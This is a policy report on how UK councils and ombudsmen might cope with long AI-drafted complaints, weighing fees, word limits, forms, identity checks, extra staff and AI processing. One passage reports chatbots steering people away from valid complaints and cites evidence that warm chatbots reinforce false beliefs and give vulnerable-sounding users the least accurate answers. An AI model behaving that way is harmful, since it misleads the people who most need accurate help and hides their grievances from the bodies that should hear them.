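AI tools may make the work more pleasant for some staff. In the Department for Work and Pensions comparison, users rated their job satisfaction about half a point higher than non-users did on a seven-point scale. The users were office staff who had mostly volunteered or been nominated, and their jobs did not centre on angry letters.

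The effect on a case officer depends largely on what managers do with the time saved. In a 35-hour week, an officer could finish about nine twenty-page complaints without AI and eleven with it. If the target stays at nine, the officer gains more than seven hours for difficult cases, training or rest. If it rises to eleven, the officer works the same hours but has two more complaints to investigate and decide. The Labour MP Charlotte Nichols told PoliticsHome that offices need twice as many staff, and that she was "not convinced AI is the answer to that".

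## Choosing between AI and other ways to cope

A council that cannot answer its complaints on time could buy an AI tool, ask people to write less, hire another case officer or fix the problems people are complaining about. These options differ in how quickly they work, what they cost, whether the law allows them and who loses out.

### How governments have responded

In 56% of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, or 47 cases, the government explicitly responded to the surge. The three main kinds of response were:

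| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools | 21 | Analysing the sentiment of comments on English local plans |
| Friction (any cost or effort that discourages people from submitting) | 14 | Blocking some IP addresses from a public consultation in Japan |
| Small redesigns | 13 | A South Korean service for checking that court case numbers are real |

The three counts add up to 48, so at least one case involved more than one kind. Most of the responses were narrow, and none of the redesigns rebuilt a whole service.

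The study did not measure whether the responses worked. Schmitz and colleagues write that the responses "appear effective" and cite Australia's return to FOI fees as an example, but elsewhere they say only that Australia has considered such fees. Their better argument is that fees, identity checks and limits on claims per person have held back earlier surges unrelated to AI. They expect governments to choose this kind of friction again because often nothing else can be introduced quickly once a surge has begun.

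### Rationing by difficulty

Adding friction is tempting partly because public services already depend on it. In *Drowning in slop* (2026), Sam Freedman argues that modern states are built around processes that are hard to use, often deliberately, which limits demand. Regulators and tribunals assume that only a few of the people who could use them will, and AI undermines that assumption. Freedman's example is employment tribunals, where complaints against employers rose by 39% in the year to March and some hearings are now listed for 2029.

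Schmitz and colleagues give a similar example from the benefits system. The Department for Work and Pensions bases its budgets on the share of eligible people who have claimed in the past, so a chatbot that helped everyone claim would push spending over budget even if every claim was correct. Demand can also rise without AI. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports went up by 33%.

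It is reasonable to argue that complaints should take some effort to write. If a complaint takes an evening, most people will complain only about things that matter to them, and officers can concentrate on those. But the effort required also depends on a person's education, free time and English. A care worker with two jobs may give up on a serious complaint that a retired solicitor would finish in a morning. Schmitz and colleagues note that friction puts off poorer and less digitally literate people most.

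For people like the care worker, a chatbot may be the first practical way to claim what they are owed. Solicitors writing in Local Government Lawyer say that having to write a formal complaint has long deterred people with legitimate grievances who lack time or legal knowledge. They add that a well-prepared complaint can help a public body spot a systemic problem.

If difficulty no longer limits demand and staffing stays the same, waiting times will. Having to wait until 2029 for a hearing is also a barrier that affects people with strong claims as much as those with weak ones. Freedman worries that governments will panic and suppress demand so severely that they hurt the people who most need help.

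### Who uses AI to complain and whether it helps

The people who find writing hardest are not always the ones who use chatbots. The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, commissioned a survey of 2,196 adults. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports that 22% had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service in the past year, and 54% of those had used AI to help. The share was 70% among under-35s and 16% among over-55s. People with more education and higher incomes were also more likely to use it.

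A survey by the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab found less use but a similar pattern (JUSTICE, *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, 2026). Of 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute, 233 (16%) had discussed it with a chatbot, and those who had were more often young, male and employed. The survey covered disputes of all kinds over two years, which may be why its figure is so much lower than 54%.

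Most people who do use AI say it helps them complain. Three quarters of the users in the Legal Ombudsman's survey agreed that it helped them understand the process and feel better equipped. The research also found that AI helped with translation and improved access for neurodivergent people.

A chatbot can also discourage people from complaining. Among people who used AI to decide whether to complain, 47% said it had influenced them not to and 32% said it had influenced them to go ahead. This does not show that AI reduces complaints overall, because some of the 47% might not have complained anyway. There is also a concern about fairness, because if a chatbot wrongly tells someone that they have no case, the council never hears about it. JUSTICE cites evidence that chatbots designed to be warm are more likely to reinforce false beliefs, and that users who sound the most vulnerable get the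 least accurate answers.

Whether AI helps people win is still unknown. The Legal Ombudsman reviewed 200 of its own case files and found that clear, focused AI-assisted complaints could help resolve a dispute, while long and legalistic ones could prolong it. It also found "a possible relationship" between heavier AI use and worse effects on resolution. But people may use AI more when a dispute is already difficult, which would produce the same pattern. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports on a review which found that the justice system measures AI by its efficiency and not by whether it helps people with their legal problems.

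### Comparing the options

No UK body appears to have tested these options against each other, so the speeds and costs below are rough judgements.

| Option | Speed | Cost to the body | Legal position in the UK | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to complainants | Days | Very low | Lawful | Almost nobody |
| Word limit | Weeks | Low | Must be proportionate, with exceptions for disabled people | People with complicated cases or difficulty editing |
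| Structured form | Months | Medium | Lawful if other routes stay open | People without internet access, if other routes are poor |
| Identity check | Months or years | High | Easiest to justify where a reply contains personal data | People without documents |
| Fee for complainants | Weeks, once authorised | Low | Usually needs legislation | Poorer people |
| Refusing repeat complaints | Immediate | Low | Lawful under a fair published policy | People whose new evidence goes unnoticed |
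| More staff | Months | High | Lawful | Other services that need the money |
| Fixing the cause | Days to years | Varies widely | Lawful, and sometimes a duty | Few people, apart from competing projects |
| AI in processing | Weeks or months | Medium, plus checking | Data protection and public law duties apply | People whose points the tool misses |

**Advice.** Ceredigion's new policy accepts that residents may use AI but asks them to check the result, because chatbots have cited English laws that do not apply in Wales, as Wallace reported. The SPSO gives similar advice in *Using AI* (2026) and adds that shorter, clearer complaints are easier to understand. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Using AI to make FOI requests* suggests people write their own draft and ask AI to improve it, so the request stays focused on what they want. Many chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey also looked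 at government websites, so some would probably see such advice. None of these bodies appears to have published figures on whether letters have become shorter.

A UK public body would generally need legal authority to charge a fee for complaints. In 2017 the Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees because they prevented access to justice. Complaining to a council is different from bringing a tribunal claim, but a fee would deter many of the same people.

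Charging professional representatives is less harmful. Since April 2025, claims companies and other professional representatives have paid the Financial Ombudsman Service £250 for each case after their first ten in a financial year. The Service had said it was receiving large numbers of poorly articulated complaints from representatives. City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul* reports that complaints fell by 31%, from 68,400 in the last quarter of 2024 to 47,300 a year later. The Independent's *Financial ombudsman sees steadier complaint levels after ‘extraordinary demand’* reports that complaints about motor finance commission also fell, so the charge was not the only cause. People who complain for themselves are exempt, which protects them but also means the charge cannot deter those who use a chatbot.

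An ombudsman can also charge the organisation that people complain about. Banks pay the Financial Ombudsman Service £650 for each case after their third in a year. The Legal Ombudsman plans large increases in its fees for law firms, which could look like "a punitive tool" (Hilborne, 2026, *LeO's planned case fees risk being seen "as punitive tool"*). A similar fee would give councils a reason to settle complaints early, but would take money from the budget that pays for case officers.

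Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity checks for the most exposed services. These checks let software enforce a limit per person, make it harder to flood a service under false names, and let forms fill in details the government already holds. Ordinary residents writing under their own names would pass, so the checks would do little about the long letters that UK councils describe.

**Refusals.** Lewisham Council's *Managing unreasonable behaviour policy* (2026) lets the council tell a persistent complainant that it will only read and file further letters unless they contain something new. Someone still has to read each letter to check, and a chatbot can easily make an old point look new. The Scottish Information Commissioner can refuse to investigate frivolous or vexatious appeals to his office, and warns that appeals which seem largely machine-generated are more likely to fall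 into that category. This power does not cover complaints to councils. Staff would also have to avoid penalising people who simply write formally.

Extra staff are expensive, but they can investigate and decide complaints as well as read and write. A case officer working one or two days a week could provide as many hours as AI saves in the earlier Wiltshire example. Fixing the cause of complaints can save much more time. If a broken payment machine led to 30 twenty-page complaints, staff would spend about 118 hours on them according to the same model, and AI would save 25 of those hours. Repairing the machine before anyone was fined would save all 118.

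Some bodies also give themselves more time. Ceredigion now allows five working days to acknowledge FOI requests, up from two, partly to help officers coordinate replies when many people ask about the same issue. This costs almost nothing, but people wait longer for an acknowledgement.

### Word limits, forms and exceptions

A limit on the number of complaints does little to reduce their length. Suppose 480 people send a council one complaint each and another 20 send five each, making 580. A limit of two per person would cut the total to 520. If every complaint were twenty pages long, staff would still have 10,400 pages to read instead of 11,600. The 20 frequent complainants could also put all their grievances into two longer letters each, and then the number of pages might not fall at all.

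A word limit would make complaints shorter, but it may not reduce the number of points in them. A chatbot could fit 30 allegations of about 33 words each into 1,000 words, and an English council should answer all of them. The chatbot could also shorten a long draft in seconds, while a person writing alone might spend an hour deciding what to leave out. A word limit could therefore be harder on people who do not use AI.

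The SPSO's online complaint form has a word limit. A 2025-26 SPSO survey found the form accessible and easy to use, but one of its key findings was that the limit should be higher so that people could give more detail. Only about a tenth of the 935 complainants surveyed replied, so the result may mainly reflect people with strong views. Even with the limit, the wait for a complaints reviewer rose from up to 25 weeks in March 2026 to up to nine months by August, according to the SPSO's notices. The wait might have been longer without the limit, but the SPSO has published no comparison.

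Coventry City Council limits length only for people whose contact it considers unreasonable. Under its *Managing unreasonable complainant contact* policy, a manager can restrict the number, length and frequency of someone's messages, or how many issues the council will consider in a given period. The manager must first check that the council has handled the original complaint properly, consider whether a disability might explain the behaviour, and ask the person to stop. The council normally reviews the restriction after six months. Restricting individuals is fairer than a general limit, but it would not prevent a first-time complainant from sending a polite twenty-page complaint.

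Structured forms can reduce the work without excluding anyone. Lewis Silkin's *Financial Ombudsman Service outlines next phase of service reforms* (2026) describes a new online complaint form and portals for consumers and businesses. The service is also adding a registration stage before investigation. HSF Kramer's *FOS confirms next phase of redress system reforms* explains that a first assessment takes over three weeks longer on average when there is a problem with key information. Legal Futures' *New approach to client complaints may be needed in age of AI* reports that the Legal Ombudsman has proposed templates for consumers, and that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, regretted that it could not review them during the consultation. There are no published results yet for the templates or the registration stage.

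Staff can also shorten their reply instead of the complaint. The Legal Ombudsman's *Data Subject Access Requests, complex complaints and AI* (2026), guidance for lawyers, describes a 35-page complaint with 45 allegations. The firm grouped the allegations under delay, communication and cost, and answered in ten pages, which the Ombudsman considered reasonable. In another example, a firm rang a client whose letter cited two nonexistent cases and found that he wanted an apology and a smaller bill, which took an hour to settle. The Ombudsman still expects staff to read the whole complaint and, by default, to deal with each point in turn.

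Any general limit needs exceptions, because the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies in Great Britain to make reasonable adjustments when a rule would put disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. Someone with a brain injury may be unable to pick out the important events in a long dispute, so a council might accept a longer letter or take the complaint by telephone. Councils have to plan for such needs in advance, so the form should explain how to ask for an exception. Public bodies must also consider the effect on equality when they adopt a policy.

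The same duties make it risky to discourage people from using AI, because some disabled people use it as a writing aid. The solicitors in Local Government Lawyer mention AI declarations and detection tools as possible measures, but say each body has to find a proportionate balance. The Property Ombudsman has ruled out compulsory declarations. Its representative Lesley Horton said legitimate complaints should not face "unnecessary barriers", according to The Negotiator's *Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*.

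### Parking fines and adult social care

Suppose an English council can afford one new system this year. People would complain through a structured form, and AI would draft replies from their answers and the council's records. The council could use it for challenges to parking fines or for complaints about adult social care.

| | Parking fines | Adult social care |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in dispute | Few, and mostly in fault logs and payment records | Many, spread across care records and conversations |
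| Possible outcomes | Cancel the fine, uphold it or accept the lower rate | Restored visits, a refund, a new assessment and others |
| Harm from a wrong refusal | Usually the cost of the fine | Someone may go without care |
| Next step | Independent tribunal | Ombudsman, with no second stage at the council |

The system suits parking fines quite well. The form would have fields for the fine number, the reason for the challenge and any fault reference, and space for a photograph. The fine number would link the challenge to the right records. The form would not prompt drivers to make legal arguments, so the driver in the earlier example would be less likely to cite *Tallis v Westbridge Council*, and the officer might not have to look for it.

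The form would still need a box for anything else the council should know. Without one, the driver could report the broken machine but could not explain that they were unable to use the one upstairs because of their father's dementia. A limit of 200 words, with exceptions for disabled people, would be enough for most drivers. The council could let the software cancel a fine when the records clearly support the driver, but leave every refusal to an officer who has read what the driver wrote.

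An easier form might bring in more challenges, since Schmitz and colleagues find that services offering money are especially exposed. But drivers can only challenge fines they have received, which limits the number of challenges. They also risk losing the lower early-payment rate if they wait for a decision, so they already have some reason not to challenge. The council should keep that rate open while it considers a challenge, or people who can't afford to lose it may pay fines they do not owe.

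The same system could be dangerous in adult social care. If the daughter who wrote a 20-page letter about bills had to use a form instead, she might choose "billing" and use her 200 words to explain the invoices, leaving out that a carer twice left her mother without food. The AI could then draft an accurate reply about the money, and nobody would learn about the food. Sending the full letter would be safer because it mentions the incidents on page 14.

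The same error rate would have very different effects in different services. If the system got 2% of refusals wrong, 1,000 refused parking challenges would include 20 mistakes, worth £1,000 in total at £50 each. At that rate, 100 refused care complaints would include only two mistakes, but either could leave someone without meals or medication.

For care complaints, the council should accept letters of any length and ask at the start whether anyone is at risk now. If a daughter complains about her mother's care, an officer should telephone her and confirm that the council may discuss her mother's records with her. AI could check every page for signs of danger, as long as the officer also reads the letter. A rule designed mainly for AI-assisted complaints could miss many of the people affected, since few over-55s in the Legal Ombudsman's survey had used AI.

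The council might do more good by spending the money on addressing the causes of care complaints. WiredGov reported that in one year the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman upheld 79% of the adult care complaints it investigated. The largest group concerned assessment and care planning. Charging was second, and the Ombudsman upheld 81% of its 229 investigations in that group. Councils might prevent some charging disputes by giving families a clear written estimate before care begins.

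The form could still help with part of the daughter's letter. Records can show whether the council billed her mother for eleven visits or nine, much as they can show whether someone paid for parking. Once an officer has read the whole letter and dealt with the missed meals, the council could handle the billing question through the same system as the fines.
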